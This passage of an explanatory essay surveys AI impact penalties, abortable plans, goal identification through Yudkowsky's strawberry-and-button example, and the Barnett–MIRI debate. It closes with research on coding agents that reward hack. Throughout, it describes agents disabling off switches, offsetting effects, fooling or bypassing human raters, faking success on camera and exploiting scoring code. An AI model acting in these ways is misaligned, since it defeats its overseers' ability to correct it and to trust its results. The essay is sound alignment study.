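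Armstrong and Levinstein also saw that an AI's impact can be too low. Painting cars pink is a change, so an AI that avoids every change will not do it. The problem is worse when the job requires a large effect, such as saving the Earth from an asteroid. They suggested splitting such a job between two AIs, each of which computes one coordinate for aiming a laser at the asteroid. Each AI minimizes its impact on the assumption that the other's answer never arrives. The laser would then miss anyway, so each AI can give the right coordinate without a penalty. But the penalty also ignores anything else that might happen when both answers do arrive, which is what the users are planning for.

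### Building a penalty

Most later work has used a framework from DeepMind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of a penalty into two choices: a baseline state s′ to compare the actual state s with, and a measure d of how far s deviates from s′. A weight β then scales the penalty against the job. At each step the agent receives

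r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is its ordinary reward for the job. The weight is supposed to separate necessary effects from unnecessary ones. An agent that has to cross a room gains only a little time by walking through a vase, so the penalty should outweigh the gain. An agent that has to make an omelette gains a lot by breaking eggs, so it should go ahead.

The simplest measure of deviation is unreachability, or how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it never can, and a designer can also discount it for the number of steps. The unreachability of the baseline s′ from the current state s is 1 − R(s; s′). Any irreversible action raises it to its maximum, so the agent gets no larger penalty for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

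Relative reachability instead asks how many states the agent has put out of reach. It averages the loss over all the states x in the set S of possible states:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of n auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could still score on goal i after taking action a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Averaged over the goals, the agent's reward becomes

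R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

where λ is the weight. The designers don't know the correct goal, or they would have used it. But spilled paint gets in the way of many different goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the correct one as well.

A small example shows how the measures differ. A robot is in a three-by-three grid with a box on the middle square. Its job is to clear that square, and it can push the box but not pull it. It earns 0.9 for leaving the box halfway along a wall and 1 for pushing it into a corner, where it is slightly less in the way. Whoever wrote this score forgot that people might want to move the box again, and the robot can't push it out of a corner.

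A state consists of the box's square and the robot's square, so there are 9 × 8 = 72 states. With the box in the middle, the robot can still reach all of them. With the box against a wall, the robot can only slide it along that wall, which leaves 3 × 8 = 24 states. In a corner the box is stuck for good, which leaves 8. If the comparison is with doing nothing, and the number of steps doesn't matter, then

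d_RR(wall) = (72 − 24)/72 = 2/3

d_RR(corner) = (72 − 8)/72 = 8/9

The box can't return to the middle from either the wall or the corner, so unreachability is 1 in both cases and gives the robot no reason to prefer the wall. With nine auxiliary goals, one for each square the box could stand on, attainable utility gives the same values as relative reachability. The robot can no longer achieve six of the goals when the box is at the wall and eight when it is in the corner, so the values are 2/3 and 8/9.

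The robot's choice then depends on the weight:

| Weight β | Corner: 1 − (8/9)β | Wall: 0.9 − (2/3)β | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0 | Corner |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0 | Wall |
| 1.5 | −0.33 | −0.10 | 0 | Do nothing |

Any weight between 0.45 and 1.35 works, but a different job may have no weight that works. If leaving the box at the wall earned only 0.7, the robot would push it into the corner at any weight below 1.125 and do nothing at any weight above that. This happens whenever the harmful plan earns more reward per unit of measured impact than the harmless one.

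Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the weight gradually until the agent does something useful, which reduces the chance of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. This is sensible if a good range of weights exists. But in the second version of the room, the first useful thing the robot would do is jam the box into the corner.

### What to compare the world with

The baseline hardly matters in that room because nothing there moves by itself. But cars are in a world that people keep changing, where each baseline creates its own problem.

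Suppose the AI measures side effects by comparing the world with a baseline, the state the world started in. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was, which they call interference. A car-painting AI with the same baseline might stop people from scrapping old cars, or from doing almost anything else they couldn't undo.

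The AI could instead compare the world with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start. It then has no reason to touch the sushi, since the person would have eaten it anyway. But in another grid, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. This is called offsetting. In an example from Arbital, an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the world's death rate where it was.

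Turner and colleagues responded with the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the baseline already includes a broken vase by the time it lands. To catch such effects, the designers have the agent simulate two futures before it acts, one in which it takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing throughout.

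Even these simulations miss some cases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, 2020) describe an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulation shows the vase breaking if the agent then stays idle. After that, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The researchers therefore recommended going back to comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start.

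But closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, since it cancels an effect of the agent's own earlier action. People want the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back on the belt, because the rescue was the point of the job and the draught was a side effect. A measure of distance between states doesn't contain that information.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for measuring side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee all over the car wouldn't count as a side effect. A better default would be to keep following the road, but someone would have to define a suitable default for every kind of job.

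### Loopholes for a cleverer AI

The agents in these grids can only push things around. A much more capable AI could reduce its penalty in ways they can't, and Arbital lists several.

An AI penalized for how far things are from where they would otherwise have been might spread across other galaxies to hold everything in its expected place. It might edit its programmers' brains so that they behave as if it had never acted. If it plans across several jobs, it might use the first one to build a weather-control system, so that its later actions don't disturb the weather.

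Weather can also make a penalty on side effects too weak. A butterfly can change where a hurricane forms a year later, so almost any action eventually changes where nearly all the air in the atmosphere ends up. An AI that has already been penalized for moving the air might as well turn it into a hurricane somewhere convenient. Armstrong suggested counting only effects that the AI can foresee, but then an AI might release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

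Armstrong also noticed a problem with backups. Suppose two AGIs share a job, and each would do all of it if the other failed. Each can then conclude that it has almost no impact, whatever the two do together, because the other would paint the cars anyway. A single AI could get the same result by building its own backup during an earlier job.

Yudkowsky once objected to a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. An AI with that penalty would spend all its effort making tiny probabilities of enormous penalties even smaller, much as the broom keeps checking its cauldron. This is one reason he wanted mild optimization as well as low impact.

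The hardest problem may be deciding which consequences to allow. People will notice that their cars are pink, and the AI should not blind them to prevent it. A rule that exempts whatever follows from the finished job would allow people to notice, but if the paint consists of nanomachines, it would also allow them to go on copying themselves. The difference is that people mind only the second consequence, and a rule based on that would depend on human values, which low impact was meant to avoid having to specify.

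Arbital considers a rule that would let the AI cause any effects typical of its job, without mentioning values. Nearly every way of painting a car leads people to notice the new color, but few lead to self-copying machines, so the rule would allow only the first effect. This may be too permissive. If shutting down a nuclear power plant typically released some radiation, people would still want the AI to release less. The rule fits a pivotal act even less well, because preventing a catastrophe changes the whole future, and an AI that minimized this effect would try to make the act fail.

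Even with an imperfect measure, the AI could list a plan's effects in order of size and ask its users about the largest. This would help with Grace's worry that the AI's preview would leave out a horrifying detail because the AI doesn't know that anyone would mind. The AI would only have to recognise that the effect is large.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

The first experiments on impact penalties used very small worlds. In 2017 DeepMind researchers released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test grids, each with a reward the agent can see and a hidden score for what the designers really want. In one grid, a box blocks the way to a goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, but a slightly longer route leaves the box where it can still be moved.

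Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure on this grid and on their conveyor belts, using a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is the unsafe behavior. In the box grid, agents with no penalty or with the unreachability penalty scored 0, while those with relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1. On the sushi belt, those two measures scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the stepwise baseline, they did well on all three grids. However, the researchers tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score. Nobody could do that in the real world, because the hidden score is what the designers failed to write down.

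Turner and colleagues tested agents on five grids, including an off-switch grid where the agent had to let itself be shut down. Their full method, with random auxiliary goals, passed every grid, and as few as five auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. Relative reachability failed two grids, including the off-switch one.

The off-switch result depends on attainable utility preservation penalizing any change in what the agent can achieve, including gains. An agent that escapes shutdown can achieve far more than one that has been switched off, so escaping brings a large penalty. When Turner and colleagues penalized only losses, the agent disabled its switch. Penalizing gains is a partial answer to the shutdown problem that doesn't require balancing the rewards for shutting down and staying on. The disadvantage is that the agent is also penalized for improvements people would welcome.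 *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 work that combines a side-effect penalty with imagined outcomes, penalizes only changes for the worse, which gives up the protection against disabling the switch.

The penalty's weight, λ, mattered as much here as in the room with the box. In Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals afterwards. With their scaling of the penalty, finishing the job was worth 1 − λ, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

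The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues gives a more principled reason for such penalties. Side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place later. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for being able to carry out a random future task. To prevent interference, it gets credit for a task only as far as the task would also have been possible if it had done nothing. If V(s) is the value of a future task from the agent's actual state and V(s′) its value from the baseline, then in a world without chance events the credit is

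min( V(s), V(s′) )

The agent gets no reward for saving the sushi, because nobody could have used it later anyway. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in worlds without chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere. They set the weight to the highest value at which the agent could still do its job, without looking at the hidden score.

They then tested the method on puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes along the way. With two boxes, an agent with no extra reward trapped both, and so did an agent rewarded for keeping its actions reversible. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the second agent had already lost its extra reward and had no reason to spare the boxes. An agent using the exact future-tasks method trapped none. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and an agent using a neural-network approximation trapped 1.04 boxes on average.

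Larger worlds required such approximations. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent might earn points for building a pattern in one area while fragile green patterns stand in its way. A SafeLife world has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids. A disturbance can also keep spreading long after the agent has left.

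In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) scaled attainable utility preservation up to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first wandered at random while a network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. That number, which had no particular meaning, became the auxiliary goal. They measured side effects by how much the green patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent.

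| Task | Side effects, relative to an agent with no penalty | Reward, relative to an agent with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few obstacles | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many obstacles | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove unwanted cells | About 75% | About the same |

It is surprising that one meaningless goal limits side effects so well, and this is the best evidence that limiting them doesn't require a list of what people value. Turner and colleagues think that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the loss. In the three tasks where the world stays still, a cruder penalty for differing from the starting state led to as few side effects as their method, or fewer. In the task where new cells appear, the agent with that penalty wandered about and usually earned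 no reward.

The new method still allowed a lot of damage, and agents could cause more while they were learning. At higher weights, they stopped moving. SafeLife also doesn't test Arbital's loopholes, since its agents can't build a backup or edit anyone's brain.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Nobody can list the possible states of an office or the internet, so researchers who work with language models have had to replace reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but uses other models as judges instead of auxiliary goals. Each judge scores a proposed action and a cautious default. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores.

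They also stopped looking for one correct weight and adjusted it during use. After each action with loss ℓ, which is 0 if nothing went wrong, the weight changes to

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the rate of violations the users will accept and η controls the size of the steps. With both set to 0.1, a violation with loss 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean action lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore holds steady when there is one violation for every nine clean actions, which is the 10 per cent the users asked for. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate converges to the target or below it, provided that the default action is always harmless and a high enough weight always makes the agent choose it.

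One test of this method used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which people have labelled unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 judged. In one game, the agent without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and earned a reward of 54. With a target of 10 per cent, the rate was 10.9 per cent and the reward 49. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate was 6.2 per cent and the reward 39.5. In a coding test, the method also kept a deliberately sabotaging agent close to the set targets, but the agent solved considerably fewer problems.

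This handles the weight better than the earlier methods did, but it learns from violations only after they have happened. Overman and Bayati note that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, and if an AI can repaint every car on Earth, a single catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from it. The method also no longer avoids human values, since the judges looked for harm, dishonesty and unfairness, and the default was whichever action involved the fewest ethical violations.

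Penalties still make agents less useful as well as less harmful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do each other favors, some of which harm a team that isn't present. A penalty cut the rate of harm among the risky favors from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also cut the share of all favors granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Automatic reports of what their earlier actions had broken seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant favors. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes the user has authorized for each office task and counts any other change as damage, so it doesn't need to measure impact. This is practical for forwarding an email but much less so for a job whose steps nobody knows in advance.

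Language models also treat some side effects as worse than others without being told to. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether a model will spend extra fuel to avoid driving over animals that its instructions don't tell it to protect. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. A reachability penalty would not include that distinction, but the models may well have learned it from the human writing they were trained on.

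### An abort button for everything the AI has built

Utility indifference allows an AI to shut down on command but leave its heavy machinery running. In the pink-cars example, the AI could switch itself off while its nanomachines kept spreading. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) therefore distinguished aborting from shutting down. A plan is abortable if it can be stopped at any point with little total impact from the steps already taken and the abort procedure itself. Before making the first nanomachine, the AI would have to design a way for it and every copy to destroy themselves quietly.

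This puts the safety requirement into the choice of plan, so the AI doesn't need a separate reason to preserve the button later. The approach also depends entirely on how impact is measured. If freezing the world counts as low impact, it is an acceptable way to abort.

Work on software agents has begun to deal with a simpler version of this problem, in which people describe in advance what each tool does. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those that an agent can undo exactly, those that it can compensate for only with some loss, and those that it can't make up for at all. Once an agent has taken an action of either of the last two kinds, no algorithm can avoid the loss. The remedy is to redesign the tools or leave irreversible steps until late in the job. *POLAR* (2026) checks before a tool runs whether the agent could reverse the resulting sequence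 of actions, and doesn't count the sequence as reversible if it affects anything outside the system. Neither would help much with a technology that the AI had just invented, because nobody would have described how to undo it.

### Christiano's alternative

Paul Christiano would have started by having the AI learn all of Yudkowsky's requirements from people's judgments of individual steps, instead of solving each requirement separately. People would consider, among other things, how well a step gets cars painted and whether it endangers bystanders.

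He gave several reasons for starting by treating the requirements as a learning problem. Researchers can find out by trying how hard each requirement is to learn. This approach also turns vague philosophical questions into precise technical ones, such as how to get a higher reward in some training environment. Future researchers will have better learning algorithms, so people today should concentrate on whatever learning can't solve. Hand-written rules also have a poor record in AI compared with learning.

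Yudkowsky (2016) worried mainly that nobody could settle his disagreement with Christiano before it became a matter of life and death. If simple systems failed to learn the requirements, Christiano could say that better prediction would fix the problem, and he might be right, but the world might end first. If they succeeded, Yudkowsky would say that the test had been too similar to the training, and that nobody had tested whether the same method would work for a superhuman AI. He also thought people were likely to die if they relied on a system without understanding, at least in the abstract, how it was supposed to work. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

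Christiano's approach has since made much more progress in practice. Language models can explain why poisonous paint is a bad idea, and no one had to write a formula for it. Even Overman and Bayati, who began with an impact formula, used the judgments of trained models as its inputs. This is good evidence that a machine can learn what people object to, but weaker evidence about plans that people can't evaluate, such as painting a billion cars with a new technology, because the tests so far use harms that people could recognise and label.

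But Yudkowsky's objection also applies to impact measures. SafeLife is even further from a superhuman AI than an office full of language-model agents, and success there wouldn't show that a formula holds up against a mind looking for loopholes. The advantage of a formula is that people can examine it before they build anything. Armstrong found the backup AGI problem by thinking about the definition of impact, and researchers can't yet examine a concept inside a neural network that way.

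## Recognising a strawberry: how to tell an AI what the job is

Limiting an AI's side effects is not much use if the AI is doing the wrong job. Suppose someone holds a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and tells an AI "do this". The AI receives only a grid of pixels. As Yudkowsky pointed out, it might take the job to be getting more pink pixels in front of the webcam, or getting people to photograph more cars. Goal identification means getting an AI to pursue what its users mean, not something that merely coincided with it in training.

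In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), Yudkowsky uses a strawberry to explain the problem of telling an AI what its task is, which is much more basic than his best-known strawberry challenge. A Task AGI has to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam, which a person could do with a trip to the supermarket. To teach the AI what counts as success, User1 puts various objects on the pedestal, and User2 watches from a control room and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there.

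After training, the AI chooses the objects itself. It could make a plastic strawberry that fools User2, or build a small robot that runs over and presses the button. Either would count as success by the only test the AI has. A third person with an override button wouldn't solve the problem, because the AI could fool or bypass that person too.

### Why the button fits better than the strawberry

Each label comes at the end of a chain of causes:

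strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 decides it is a strawberry → User2 presses the button

User2 wants the AI to care about the strawberry on the pedestal, but she can only point to it by pressing the button. The AI could learn a concept based on almost any link in the chain of causes leading to the button press, such as "objects that come from strawberry farms" or "objects that User2 takes for strawberries".

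Concepts from later in the chain fit the labels better. If User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, neither strawberries nor User2's beliefs explain the resulting label.

| Concept | Real strawberry | Plastic one that fools User2 | Scarf, when User2 slips | Robot presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strawberry is on the pedestal | Yes | No | No | No |
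| User2 thinks a strawberry is on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Something presses the button | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label the AI receives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A learning system usually favors simple concepts, so it might choose "strawberry" even if that concept gets a few labels wrong. This protection weakens as the AI sees more objects. Suppose it sees 1,000 objects and the strawberry concept gets three labels wrong. Listing the exceptions takes about log₂ C(1000, 3) ≈ 27 bits, where C(1000, 3) is the number of ways to choose three objects out of 1,000. The button concept has no exceptions to list, so the system favors it if it takes fewer than 27 extra bits to describe. With a million objects and the same error rate, listing the exceptions takes more than 29,000 bits, while the button concept is no longer than before. The button concept also becomes easier for the AI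 to describe as it learns more about people and buttons.

Yudkowsky therefore expected the problem to appear late. An AI that understood strawberries but not psychology would learn roughly the right concept and pass its tests. Only once it could model User2 could it learn a concept that fit the labels better. This assumes that the AI keeps fitting its goal to the labels as it gets smarter. If its goal stopped changing when training ended, it would have no reason to want the labels, even if learning about User2 revealed new ways to get them.

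One possible remedy is to make the AI look for a direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the button, and forbid it to reason through User2. Yudkowsky worried that the AI might still learn some very complicated property of the object that amounts to looking convincing to User2. He still thought machine learning might solve this. For example, an algorithm might keep everything it infers about User2 in one part of its model, or stop the strawberry concept from growing more complicated once it worked well enough. He suggested testing such ideas with a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes and an AI that gets new ways to reach the button only after training.

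A real robot had already done something similar by 2016. Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, described a conversation with the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group had shown a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to do whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, although it was far away. The researchers fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its joints. Christiano thought the case was a nice illustration but didn't show the full difficulty. The fix worked because the robot could make the camera image misleading but couldn't do the same to the joint readings, and a more capable machine might have been able to do both.

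### Tanks or sunny days

Sometimes the training examples fit several concepts equally well, even when every label is correct. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* retells what it calls an old fable of machine learning, in which a neural network was trained to detect tanks hidden in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, or just bright pictures from dim ones.

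Brightness is by far the simplest of these concepts, so a learner that always prefers simplicity will choose it. A person looking at the same pictures might notice the ambiguity and ask which concept the user meant. Arbital suggests that the person could instead produce new pictures that separate the possibilities, such as a tank on a cloudy day, if that were easier. Yudkowsky wanted an AGI to do the same.

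For the strawberry, this only works if the AI asks in the right way. To find out whether User2 meant real strawberries or anything that looks like one, it might put a plastic strawberry on the pedestal. If User2 doesn't notice that it's plastic and presses the button, the AI concludes that plastic ones count. It could also press the button itself when the pedestal is empty, and conclude that this counts too. Every real experiment favors the later link in the chain, whether that is the strawberry's appearance or the button press, over the strawberry itself. Yudkowsky therefore thought the AI might have to ask in words, or describe a hypothetical case in enough detail that User2 would know the strawberry was plastic.

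The AI also has to identify which questions are worth asking. MIRI researchers imagined a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second, and doesn't ask whether people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. This is much less of a concern with language models, because they learn from their training text that people care more about brains than about elevation.

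### A burrito that isn't poisonous

An AI can't ask about every possibility, so Yudkowsky also wanted it to interpret its examples narrowly. A conservative concept is a simple one that fits the given examples and admits as few other cases as possible. In his illustration, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, and 4, 14 and 28 do not.

| Concept | Members | Simple? | Conservative? |
|---|---|---|---|
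| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | Yes | No |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | No | Yes |

Emma Borhanian, a commenter, asked whether the bare list was more complex than the primes, since a learner must first define "prime". With only four examples, she thought, the definition might add more complexity than it saved. Her objection is fair and shows that the method depends on which ideas the AI already has. The narrow concept a person would find natural may look contrived to an AI that has no notion of a prime.

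In Yudkowsky's practical example, users show an AI five burritos and five other things, then ask for a sixth burrito. None of the examples was poisonous, so the simplest rule that separates the two groups may still allow poison. The users could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin to the negative examples, but the AI might learn to avoid only botulinum and use ricin instead. With a conservative concept of a burrito, the AI would make something very like the five good ones, which contained no poison, so the users wouldn't have to think of every poison.

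The same idea applies to plans. A conservative planner would cook the burrito from shop ingredients instead of assembling it with nanomachines, and buy its strawberry from the supermarket that User1 used. Conservative planning could also be a backup if a measure of side effects had a loophole. Dismantling stars to build more pink cars would be unusual, so the AI would avoid it or at least ask first.

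An AI that keeps to familiar methods can still choose terrible ones. An early proposal for aligning AI was to train it on pictures of smiling people, and the standard objection was that it might fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky suggested that a conservative AI would want smiles on real human heads, but might produce them with heroin, because drugs already make people smile. He considered this closer to the intended goal but not a solution. A powerful AI might also search through everything that still fits the narrow concept and find a dangerous case.

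### Christiano's two cases

Christiano thought it more natural for the AI to consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make the thing most likely to be one. Yudkowsky doubted that this was the same as being conservative. If the users rejected stale burritos and accepted fresh ones, the AI might make something fresher than any burrito has ever been. As with the strawberry, the AI might even learn how people classify burritos and present a strange object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain it is one.

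Christiano (2016) then divided the problem into two cases:

- The users hope that the AI will extend the concept "burrito" to new objects in the way they intended.
- The users define a burrito as whatever a certain evaluation process would accept, given enough time. They can actually run the process, and hope only that the AI won't make mistakes.

He felt hopeless about the intended-meaning case, but he thought conservatism needs no special work if an evaluation process exists. An AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can earn a high reward by making things that fit it, so ordinary training will lead it to do so.

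Both verdicts puzzled Yudkowsky. It seemed to him much easier to generalize cautiously from a few burritos than to define an ideal judge, which would have to detect every poison that people could discover with unlimited computing power. Christiano's argument also seemed to him to require a burrito-rating machine that no AI could tamper with and that would catch even poisons its builders didn't know about.

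Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the AI making the burritos. If the judge checks one burrito in a hundred, it can spend 50 times the resources the AI uses to make one and still use only half as much overall. It could examine the AI's plans before they were carried out, and inspect its computations as well as the finished burrito. He accepted that the AI might still think of a deception that the judge did not, and called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

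Language models have done surprisingly well at the case Christiano found hopeless, since they apply words like "burrito" to new situations much as people would. The case he preferred looks more like the way companies now train AI agents, using an automatic judge to decide whether the agent has done its job. The tampering that Yudkowsky raised as an objection has become a practical problem in that kind of training.

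### The dispute of 2023

In October 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, should have made MIRI more optimistic. He acknowledged that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand human values. He distinguished understanding from value identification, which means having a usable function that tells people how good or bad an outcome is. An AI that understands values might still lie about them or stay silent, so its understanding alone doesn't provide such a function.

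According to Barnett, MIRI had thought it hard both to write down a function that matches an ordinary person's judgement and to get an AI to care about maximizing it. He pointed out that Soares's talk about the cauldron had separated these problems and presented both as serious work. Soares had also written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". But Barnett said that anyone could now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as sensible as an average person's. He considered this substantial progress on the first problem, though it didn't make GPT-4 care about the answer. He did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

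Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences. He said he had always expected a superintelligence to predict easily what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to get into the AI's preferences, and nobody knew how to do that. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful only if the machine could work. In May 2024 he added a similar note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that critics were misrepresenting the essay. One reader who later reviewed Barnett's post found the note implausible because the essay's story of a wish-granting device reads so much like a parable about AI.

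Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, explained why understanding might be easier to get than good preferences. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail and it does worse at nearly everything, but an AI that cares nothing for people can be just as good at astrophysics. A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers can use training to penalize bad behavior just as they penalize bad predictions. That works for behavior they can observe and judge correctly. User2 can correct an AI that offers her a scarf, but if it offers a plastic strawberry that fools her, her feedback will reinforce the mistake.

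Soares had a different objection. He said the hard part of specifying values was always finding a concept that would still be worth pursuing when a very powerful AI pursued it as hard as it could, rather than knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labor. Good answers to ethical dilemmas, he said, don't provide such a concept. Barnett asked him to predict something humans could do that models would not soon be able to do. Soares predicted that the coming models, if trained only on writing from before 1990, would not come up with an idea like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what a superintelligent machine should do. He admitted this was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind.

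Another participant argued that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to point to, not just the intended one. An AI that has read the whole internet needs very few extra bits to describe a strawberry, and very few to describe User2's button. If both descriptions get shorter together, the AI is no more likely to end up with the right goal.

Barnett seems to be right that MIRI's examples made specifying a goal look harder than it has proved. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early, before it could match people at science in general. A developer who wanted a non-poisonous burrito in 2016 needed something like a conservative concept, but can now just ask for a burrito. Asking works only if the AI acts on what it knows the developer meant, though, and Yudkowsky said that was the part of the problem he had been talking about.

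Both sides have kept to their positions. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence returns to the question in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* It accepts that human concepts may become mixed into whatever drives an AI, but denies that the resulting drives would be good. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied to the book with an essay called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The complaint in the title has some force, because however well an AI behaves, it might know what its users want without caring about it. An AI that knows what its users want but does something else is easier to recognise.

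### Models that pass the test without doing the job

Training for programming resembles the strawberry experiment quite closely. Developers give a coding agent a snapshot of some software and a description of a problem, then reward the agent if its code passes a hidden set of tests. The users want working software, and passing the tests comes later in the chain of causes, like User2's button.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. They did this by reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the intended job. Some exploited bugs in the scoring code, and others subverted the setup of the task. When METR asked the models about this behaviour, they correctly identified it as something users didn't want and disavowed it.

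That is good evidence that a model can understand a goal without pursuing it, as Yudkowsky had argued. It doesn't refute Barnett's narrower claim, because the models gave the right answer when asked. But Barnett had also said that GPT-4 generally did what he intended, and a year later he wrote that language models usually follow instructions as the user intends. That may well be correct for everyday requests. METR found the exceptions on difficult, automatically scored tasks, where cheating is most rewarding.

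*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) set out to find such tasks. The researchers generated a large pool of programming problems, had models attempt each one repeatedly, and used the variation in reward to identify the hard ones. They then read through what leading models had done and found that, on hard problems, the models tended to get the answer from somewhere instead of working it out. The models differed in how often they did this and how far they would go. Some recognised that they were in a sealed-off benchmark and exploited it anyway.

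A model that knows it is taking a test might reasonably think that people only want a high score, and it might behave better with a real customer. The researchers also chose problems for their difficulty, so the results can't show how often models cheat in ordinary work. But hard problems are the relevant ones for a Task AGI, because its users would want it for jobs they couldn't do themselves.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the problem without having to catch an agent cheating. It consists of 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an entire operating system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, which checks features one at a time. The second set is hidden and checks the same features in combination, as real users would use them. The measure of reward hacking is

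gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap remained and grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. On that trend, an agent with a gap of 5 points on a 1,000-line program would have a gap of 33 points at 10,000 lines and 61 at 100,000.

This is strong evidence that visible tests are a poor way to tell an agent what the job is, especially when the job is large. It is weaker evidence about what the agent is trying to do. Features that work separately often fail together because of honest mistakes, and a long program has more places for such mistakes. Smaller models also had larger gaps. If the main cause were an increasingly clever pursuit of the tests, one might expect larger gaps in larger models, since Yudkowsky argues that a smarter AI is better at finding the concept that fits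 the button. METR's examples don't have this ambiguity, because an agent doesn't rewrite the scoring procedure through poor programming.

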